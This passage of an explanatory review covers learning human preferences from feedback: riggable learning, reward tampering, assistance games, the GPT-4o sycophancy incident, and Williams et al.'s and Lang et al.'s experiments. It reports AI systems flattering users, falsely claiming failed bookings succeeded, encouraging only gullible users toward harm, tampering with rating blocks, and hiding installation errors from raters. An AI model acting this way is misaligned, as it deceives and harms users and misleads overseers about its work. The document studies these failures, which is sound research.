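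The model then took the role of the user. It received a track record that set how strongly it expected success, followed by an outcome, and had to report what had happened. It reported every success correctly, but it also reported up to 35% of failures as successes, and did so more often when it had expected success.

This agrees less closely with Biechy and colleagues' definition of confirmation bias than they say. The 35% peak came at an expected success rate of 83%, where the formula they fitted to the answers gives only about 12%. In that formula, the chance of missing a failure starts to approach 100% only when the expected success rate exceeds about 95%, which is above the range they tested. The trap depends on expectations that high, so the experiment provides little evidence that the model would fall into it, and none about whether people would.

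### Could anyone use the test?

Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away from a real product. A user who leaves may be annoyed or tired without having changed her mind about the option, so an experiment would need a randomized control group to separate these reasons. A user who stays may be acting out of habit, or may be choosing strategically, as some users of recommender systems do.

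The user may also know the tool well. An unbiased user who has seen it give 500 right answers and 100 wrong ones expects it to be right 83% of the time, and after 16 forced failures she still expects 81%. She would keep using the tool, and an assistant that stopped there would wrongly conclude that she was biased, although her belief would be more accurate than the evidence the assistant had invented by forcing the failures. The theorem handles this by requiring more failures when the user's belief is stronger, but the assistant then has to know how strong that belief is.

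A question-answering tool that fails on purpose raises an ethical problem more serious than inconvenience, because people may act on its wrong answers. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that tests should use consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that participants can check. But consenting participants who know that the assistant may be faking failures have a good reason to ignore those failures, and would then look exactly like people with confirmation bias.

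If the assistant can find out which of the user's past answers were actually wrong, showing her those answers seems a better approach. It would give her true information, and her reaction would still reveal something about how she treats unwelcome evidence. Detecting a bias doesn't by itself make anyone better off, so a useful test should also measure whether the user benefits.

Data from many users might reduce the need for tests. If thousands of people use the same tools, their combined choices could help the assistant estimate how good the tools are, and it could then test only the users it was still unsure about. This works only if the assistant can make assumptions about users' tools. Without such assumptions, a population of biased users can look like an unbiased population with different tools.

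### When nothing is assumed about the person

These models assume that the user wants right answers and learns from what she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

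For example, a user who mostly opens tool B may want right answers and be good at getting them, want wrong answers and be bad at getting them, or want nothing and just happen to behave this way. The observer can't tell which is true by watching her in more situations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows what she would do in every situation, including how she would react to forced failures. Forced failures can reveal confirmation bias only because Biechy and colleagues assume what the user wants and how she learns.

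Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so "wants right answers and pursues them" is about as simple as "wants wrong answers and avoids them". The explanation that she wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

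A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, and what counts as simple also depends on the programming language. The point about reversed preferences holds in any language where adding a minus sign is easy.

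They illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet from a very confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help only an observer who assumes that she then acts on what she wants.

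Identifying preferences therefore requires assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the paths of simulated diners. One diner avoided a doughnut shop by taking a long route to a vegetarian café, and people rated avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation.

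That agreement depended on their knowing that the diner had chosen the café before and had accurate information. Without that background, Evans and colleagues' algorithm also allows for the possibility that the diner was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. It can compare these explanations because its designers specified in advance which biases and false beliefs a person might have.

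Knowing what someone wants can also help to identify her biases, but only where they change her behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers with known goals who tended to notice or overlook certain objects, and tried to recover those tendencies from 125 drives each. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones much better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car was penalised so heavily that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars anyway, so the bias rarely showed in their driving.

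### A perfect fit to the wrong person

Hong and colleagues avoid the identifiability problem by assuming that, under the correct human model, exactly one reward function fits the data best. They then bound how much a slightly wrong human model can distort the inferred reward. This can seem to conflict with the two-tool example, where the unbiased model fits the picks perfectly but still gives the wrong rates.

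The bound compares how the real and the assumed person would act *given the same true rewards*. With tools that are right 20% and 60% of the time, an unbiased user would behave differently from the biased one, so the difference between the models is not zero and we should expect an error in the inferred rates. But the designer can't see that difference, only that his model predicts the biased user's picks as well as any model could.

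If the designer knew u and v, he could use the formula for the perceived rate to convert the apparent 60% back into 20%, unless u and v were equal. Hong and colleagues' result suggests that approximate values would also be useful, as long as the person satisfies their strong log-concavity assumption. They give a counterexample to that assumption on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As that reward rises, a person who prefers to go up may stop and later start again, which the assumption rules out.

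The paper also derives bounds for particular biases. For false beliefs about what actions do, the bound on the difference in behaviour is proportional to the size of the false belief and to 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That expression equals 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound guarantees very little in long tasks. The simulations were more encouraging. In Lunar Lander, a program whose training was cut short stood in for people still learning the game, and the error in the inferred reward shrank as the program's play approached the assumed near-optimal play.

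### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyzes people like these theoretically. The learner sees the reward of each action she takes, while an observer sees only the actions. The results depend on what the observer may assume about how the learner improves.

One possible assumption is that she has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by copying her latest choice. Over the whole period, it loses at most one more unit of reward than she does.

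But the observer can't learn how much better that action is. Suppose she always opens tool B. The two tools may be equally good, or tool A may be useless, and she has no regret either way. Any estimate of the gap in value between them will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and more data won't help because she never does anything else.

The alternative assumption is that her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. How often she takes the worse action then reveals the gap. If she ends up choosing one action 73% of the time and another 27%, the difference in their rewards is

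ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β

which is about 1 when β is 1. The observer has to know β, since the same frequencies imply a difference of only 0.5 when β is 2. It also has to fix the total of all the rewards, because adding the same amount to each wouldn't change her choices.

The paper proves that, under these conditions, an observer can recover the full reward function from how often she takes each action. If she improves quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The bound on this error is inversely proportional to how often she takes her rarest action, so the guarantee is weak if she almost never takes it. This is why it is easier to infer rewards from a person who keeps making mistakes than from one who becomes perfect.

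Both versions assume that the user eventually learns the truth about her options. The user who mistakes half of the wrong answers for right ones never does, because her beliefs settle at 60% and 80%. If her choices followed the Boltzmann pattern, the observer would recover those beliefs accurately but report half of the true gap. If she had confirmation bias and had fallen into the trap, an observer that copied her latest choice would pick the worse option for as long as she did.

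## Formal models of learners that influence their own feedback

Any agent that acts while it learns chooses its evidence to some extent. An assistant does this, for example, when it makes a tool fail in order to test its user. If the agent is also trying to collect reward, its best strategy may be to steer the feedback towards a preference that is easy to satisfy.

In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a way to distinguish learning from steering what is learned. A *learning process* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions based on everything the agent has done and observed. It is *biased* if the expected final probabilities depend on the agent's policy.

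Bias in Armstrong's sense concerns the agent's control over its conclusion, so it differs from inference bias, which concerns whether the conclusion is right. A program that always concluded that its user likes long replies would be unbiased in Armstrong's sense but wrong about every user who likes short ones.

### A leading question

Suppose a program that drafts e-mails assigns a 50% probability to its user wanting short replies and 50% to her wanting long ones. If it asks neutrally which she prefers and she answers truthfully, its probability for "short" is equally likely to rise to 100% or fall to 0%. The expected probability after asking is therefore 50%, the same as before.

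The program could instead ask, "You'd like me to keep these short, wouldn't you?" Suppose half of users want short replies and half want long ones. Those who want short replies always say yes, and 80% of those who want long ones also say yes, to be agreeable, so 90% of all answers are yes. A program that takes answers at face value becomes certain of "short" after every yes, so asking the question raises the average probability it assigns to "short" from 50% to 90%.

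A program that accounts for the leading uses Bayes' rule. A yes raises its probability for "short" only to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, and a no lowers it to 0. The average over the two answers is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 0% = 50%.

The bias comes from the update rule, not from the question. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each answer is, always equals the starting probability.

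The update rule also determines which questions the program has an incentive to ask. Suppose a short reply is worth 10 points to a user who wants short replies. A long reply is worth only 4 to a user who wants long ones, because the program is not very good at writing them. A reply of the wrong length is worth nothing.

| Question and update rule | Reward the program expects | Reward the user gets on average |
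|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Leading question, taken at face value | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Leading question, allowing for the leading | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The program that takes answers at face value chooses the leading question, which raises its estimate of its own success but leaves the user 1.6 points worse off. The program that accounts for the question's influence on the answer chooses the neutral question, because the leading one gives it worse information. This second program needs the correct rate at which people say yes to be agreeable. If this rate were wrongly set at 60%, the program would be too confident after a yes, but it would still choose the neutral question.

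### Choices that are worse whatever the person wants

A biased learner may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes an agent that always values asking permission above acting without it. If the agent gives someone heroin unasked, it sees their ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it compares the 5 it would get for doing so with the 1 it would get for asking.

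The commenter suggests having the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards. This removes the incentive to steer its feedback, but an agent that ignores what it will learn also has no reason to ask questions. The current estimate also still depends on what the agent did earlier, as the reply to the comment points out.

A choice can be right even if it looks bad under every candidate reward function. Suppose an agent can find out which of two equally likely reward functions is correct and then act on it, earning 1 point under the correct function and −2 under the other. Its average score under each function is −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. But it always earns 1 under the correct function, so it should go ahead.

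### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a designer might want. A learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent can expect to learn is the same whatever policy it follows, which is nearly the same as being unbiased. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change the answer:

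P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

In an example that illustrates the difference, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent it asks. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child believes | The learning process is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
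| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whichever parent it asks, but if they disagree, its choice of parent decides the answer |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | It picks its career by picking a parent |

In the middle row, no fact about the parents can serve as the correct answer. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking the mother makes the child certain of banker, so banker must be correct. But asking the father makes the child certain of doctor, so doctor must be correct in the same case.

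Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process. The matching process can be rather contrived. For the child in the middle row, the correct reward must be 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would say banker.

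The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an unriggable learner will behave well. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent changes the rule and plays to lose.

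### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose making a learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

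Two agents were tested on the child's choice of career in a small grid, where they lost 0.1 points for each move. The counterfactual agent took the correct career to be the one the mother would name if asked. The standard agent used the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and gave each career equal weight if it asked neither.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward it gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
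|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers count the mother's answer as the truth. This assumption doesn't matter when both parents would say "doctor", so that case is the most informative. In it, the standard agent can predict the answer and avoids asking because hearing it would lower its reward.

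For the e-mail program, the counterfactual would be what the user would have chosen if the program had never interacted with her, which it can't observe while it is interacting with her. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" a "parent". This is a serious drawback, because much of the appeal of interactive feedback is that people can correct a system as they go.

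### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a change that is easier to make. In *decoupled approval*, the agent does the following at each step:

1. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the person to rate the other, called the *query*.
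3. It makes the query more or less likely in future according to the rating, without considering how this will affect later ratings.

Suppose the e-mail program can write a helpful draft that deserves a rating of 1 or a flattering one that deserves 0. The flattering draft puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to whatever rating she gives next. If she rates the draft she just received, the flattering draft gets 5 and the helpful one gets 1, so the program learns to flatter. Suppose instead that the program chooses independently which kind of draft to show her and which kind to ask her to rate, with both kinds equally likely each time. Her good mood then adds 2.5 on average to both ratings, so helpful drafts get 3.5 and flattering ones get 2.5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

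For this to work, the corruption must be *additive and query-independent*:

observed rating = true rating + offset

The offset can depend on the situation the agent's action produced, but not on which action the person is rating. Uesato and colleagues prove that the policy then changes, on average, exactly as it would with uncorrupted ratings, because the same amount added to every action's rating cancels out, as it does in COACH.

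The condition fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the flattering draft convinces the user that flattery is good for her, which adds 5 to her next rating if the query is flattering and nothing if it is helpful. If the program sends flattery with probability p, flattering queries get 5p on average and helpful ones get 1. The program therefore learns to flatter if it already flatters more than 20% of the time, and to stop if it flatters less. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method would still work if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

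The method was tested in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change a rating by moving the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
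| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on rewards it couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which is a sensible baseline. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval and ignoring later ratings, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Penalising tampering worked badly, as an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

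The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't require people to judge what an action would have led to, which is the hard part for them. Many kinds of interactive feedback can't be decoupled, because someone who pushes a robot arm or skips a song is reacting to what the agent did.

### Modelling influence instead of preventing it

In *assistance games*, the agent can influence people's feedback but must take that influence into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only she knows. The robot infers this function from what she does, using a model of her that includes how she responds to the robot. Her preferences are fixed, so this learning is uninfluenceable if the robot's model of her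 is right. The robot then has a reason to ask informative questions but no incentive to ask leading ones.

The person also has a reason to teach. In one example, she can make two items in total, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from the choices they would make alone. (The participants who gave up money to train an AI did so too.)

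Finding the best strategies for both players is difficult. *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims to solve larger games and reports that earlier work covered small games with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. In its model, the person's actions depend only on the current state and her goal, so she can't become more demanding as the assistant improves unless the state includes the history of the interaction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

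*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which a person and an AI assistant are both learning. It proves that their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best they could achieve. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / T^(1/4), or 1 / √T if they agree beforehand on what the person's actions mean. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which few users will do.

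### Interactive inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers rewards from behaviour, usually that of someone acting alone. In the interactive version, the learner's own actions affect what the other person does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that opens doors in a maze for a person who can't open them herself. If the robot opens only the left door and she goes through it, a learner that ignores the robot's effect on her choice may infer that she wanted to go left. A learner that models her response can account for her lack of choice, and can open both doors to find out more about what she wants.

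*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) turns this into an algorithm. The learner commits to a policy, observes how the other player responds, and rules out every reward function that would make that response suboptimal. It then selects one of the remaining candidates partly at random, commits to the best policy for it, and repeats. The learner's influence is useful here because each new policy can prompt a response that rules out more candidates.

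Mao and colleagues extend the approach to players with different goals, such as a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. Their algorithm, BISIRL, has two levels. The lower level finds the reward function that makes the other player's observed behaviour most likely, given the learner's behaviour so far. The upper level adjusts the learner's behaviour to increase the learner's own reward, taking into account how the lower level's estimate would change in response. The learner then interacts again and collects new data.

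They compared BISIRL with four other methods in four simulations. One of these learned from demonstrations by both players and scored about as well as a method that knew both rewards. The table shows the learner's average reward with BISIRL and the other three:

| Simulation | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Assumes both want the same | Ignores mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
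| Fighting together in StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot moving near a person | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Defending a computer system | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5% of the result with known rewards in every simulation. The higher scores in the first row don't indicate success, because the researchers simulated both sides using the inferred rewards. A learner that misjudged the adversary was therefore probably playing against one that behaved unrealistically.

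These results show that BISIRL can find good policies, but not that it recovers what the other player values, since different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. The proof doesn't show this either. It shows that the average squared gradient of the learner's objective shrinks in proportion to 1 / √K over K rounds, so the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help. All the "experts", including the "person" near the robot, were programs that pursued a fixed reward, and none had false beliefs or tried to teach the learner.

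### When the preferences themselves change

An agent can also change what a person wants, which is a different problem from distorting what she says. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that changes over time, partly in response to the agent's actions. The model assumes that the designer knows every preference the person might come to have and how each would arise. Even then, the designer has to decide which of those preferences the agent should serve.

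In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first recommendation at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the recommender maximises Bob's total reward, as he judges it at each moment, it should convert him whenever it will make at least three recommendations. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

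Serving Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule fails Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant following this rule would make him a poet and keep him one, and by his later judgement he would lose 10 points per step. The rule can also lock preferences in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and convert him back if he ever changed his mind.

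Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| What the agent maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Reward as the person judged it at the start | Can lock preferences in, or cause later misery |
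| Reward by the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Can't value improvements on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | May leave little for the agent to do |
| Reward from the next step only | Makes the agent less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Reward by one set of preferences that the designer selects | Requires the designer to justify the selection |
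| Only improvements on inaction by every set of preferences | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chat assistants to the second objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, which can reward flattering or misleading them. Decoupled approval optimises only the next rating, but they show that ignoring later rewards does not always prevent harmful influence. Clickbait earns more reward now but loses trust later, so only an agent that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Planning ahead can also give an agent a reason to change people. If changing someone loses 100 points once and gains 1 point per step afterwards, it increases total reward for any agent that plans more than about 100 steps ahead.

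Which influence is legitimate can't be determined from the mathematics alone. Bob's numbers would equally fit a man who dreads his first piano lesson and later loves playing, and most people would judge that influence quite differently. Carroll and colleagues' *ParetoUD*, the last objective in the table, doesn't require an answer to this question. It allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the agent doing nothing, so in Bob's case the agent must do nothing.

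Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action qualifies, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count.

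## Chat and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Carroll and colleagues are concerned that raters may reward a reply because it misled them. This concern applies to any assistant whose answers people rate after reading them, but it is more serious when the raters are the assistant's own users. Users ask about their own health, money, relationships and code, and often rate an answer before acting on it.

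### How a reaction becomes a training signal

An assistant's developer can record many kinds of reaction, but each has more than one explanation:

| Reaction | What a learner might conclude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply was good or bad | The reply agreed with the user, or gave her unwelcome news |
| Choice between two replies | The chosen reply was better | It sounded more confident |
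| Follow-up message | Thanks mean success, and a repeated question means failure | She hasn't tried the advice yet |
| Edit | Her version is better than the original | She added a fact the assistant couldn't have known |
| Accepted code suggestion | The suggestion was useful | She accepted it in order to rewrite it |
| Interruption | The agent was doing something wrong | She remembered something she had forgotten to ask for |

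Standard RLHF uses comparisons between two outputs for the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to only one. A developer can train a reward model to predict whether a user will click thumbs-up, then use the prediction as a reward. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead makes replies that users liked more likely and replies they disliked less likely, without needing pairs. When a user edits a reply, the original and the edited version form a pair, since she presumably prefers her own version. If the feedback is a follow-up message, a program first has to decide whether the user sounds satisfied.

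The designer of a coding assistant also has to decide when the assistant should stay silent. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and silence earns 0. If the user accepts with probability q, a suggestion earns 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 points on average, so the assistant should make one only if q is above 25%. That cutoff depends on the designer's guess about how much a bad suggestion annoys people, which the designer can't learn from acceptances alone.

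OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, confirms that the company trains its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals. Other developers' practice is less clear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants, although developers now often add synthetic data. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but "human feedback" includes the judgements of paid raters, so their remark doesn't establish that Anthropic trains Claude on users' ratings.

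Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that users' feedback costs the developer nothing, can keep coming in after release, and could help an assistant adapt to each person. It also comes from real tasks. A paid rater has to guess whether a piece of code would work in someone else's project, while the user can run it. Users also have to live with a bad answer, which gives them a claim to be heard that a paid rater doesn't have.

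### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, explains what the company had changed. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each reply, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes they together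 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can easily do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while newer signals such as thumbs score them at 0.3 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI gave no weights.) The main signal starts with 80% of the weight, and each of three changes shifts 10 percentage points to the newer signals:

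| Weight of the main signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the update) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% (any one change) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 50% (all three changes) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A developer who tested each change separately would find that the frank reply still won. Training on all three would favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

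The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will record an improvement. A useful check needs evidence that doesn't share the bias of the training signal. In this case, that evidence was the testers' unease.

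OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the signals it monitored, so users' reactions may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

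OpenAI attributes only part of the sycophancy to user feedback. In its first account, it says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, more cautious account, it says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and calls the whole explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the results, but it reports no such experiment.

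It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings in training was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had added a reward based on them for the first time, and said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But the first account describes such ratings as a normal part of training. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using them, but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying its release.

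### Training on nothing but simulated thumbs

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had trained language models with simulated user ratings as the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tasks. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers used KTO to adjust the model to the ratings, then collected new conversations with the adjusted model.

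In one task, the assistant had to make a booking with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by things such as drugs or theft. If users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

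Most real people would presumably not thank a therapist for this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with 98% of users giving sensible ratings and only 2% who were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from information about them, and encouraged only them. A model that had to treat everyone the same would have followed the majority's ratings. The ability to adapt to each user, one of the attractions of this data, therefore made the harm possible.

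Harm to so few people is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of the gullible users. The model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues it had learned to respond to.

Williams and colleagues found the problem surprisingly difficult to prevent. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but it could also make the manipulation subtler. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

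The researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, and acknowledge that one of their four tasks was unrealistic. They also found the effect in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and dated by 2026 standards. The experiment shows what behaviour exploitable ratings reward in training, but not how many real users give such ratings or how often current assistants manipulate users. GPT-4o's sycophancy is a partial real-world counterpart. OpenAI was also using other reward signals, and it described a general change in the model's behaviour without suggesting that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

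### When the rater sees only a log

The booking assistant could lie because its users saw only what it told them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees part of what the agent did and forms a belief about the rest. She then compares outcomes by the Boltzmann rule, using the value she expects each to have given that belief. The learner wrongly assumes that she saw everything.

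In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for calculations. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case the log records any error. It can also add a command that hides errors, or stop after the driver. The outcomes are worth:

- 11 if CUDA installs successfully
- 1 if the agent stops after the driver
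- −4 if the installation fails and the log records the error
- −5 if it fails and the agent has hidden the error

If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. A rater who considers the two equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
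|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

An agent trained on the rater's comparisons will hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate it. This can happen even if the rater isn't naive, since a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one unless she is more than 83% sure that the log conceals an error.

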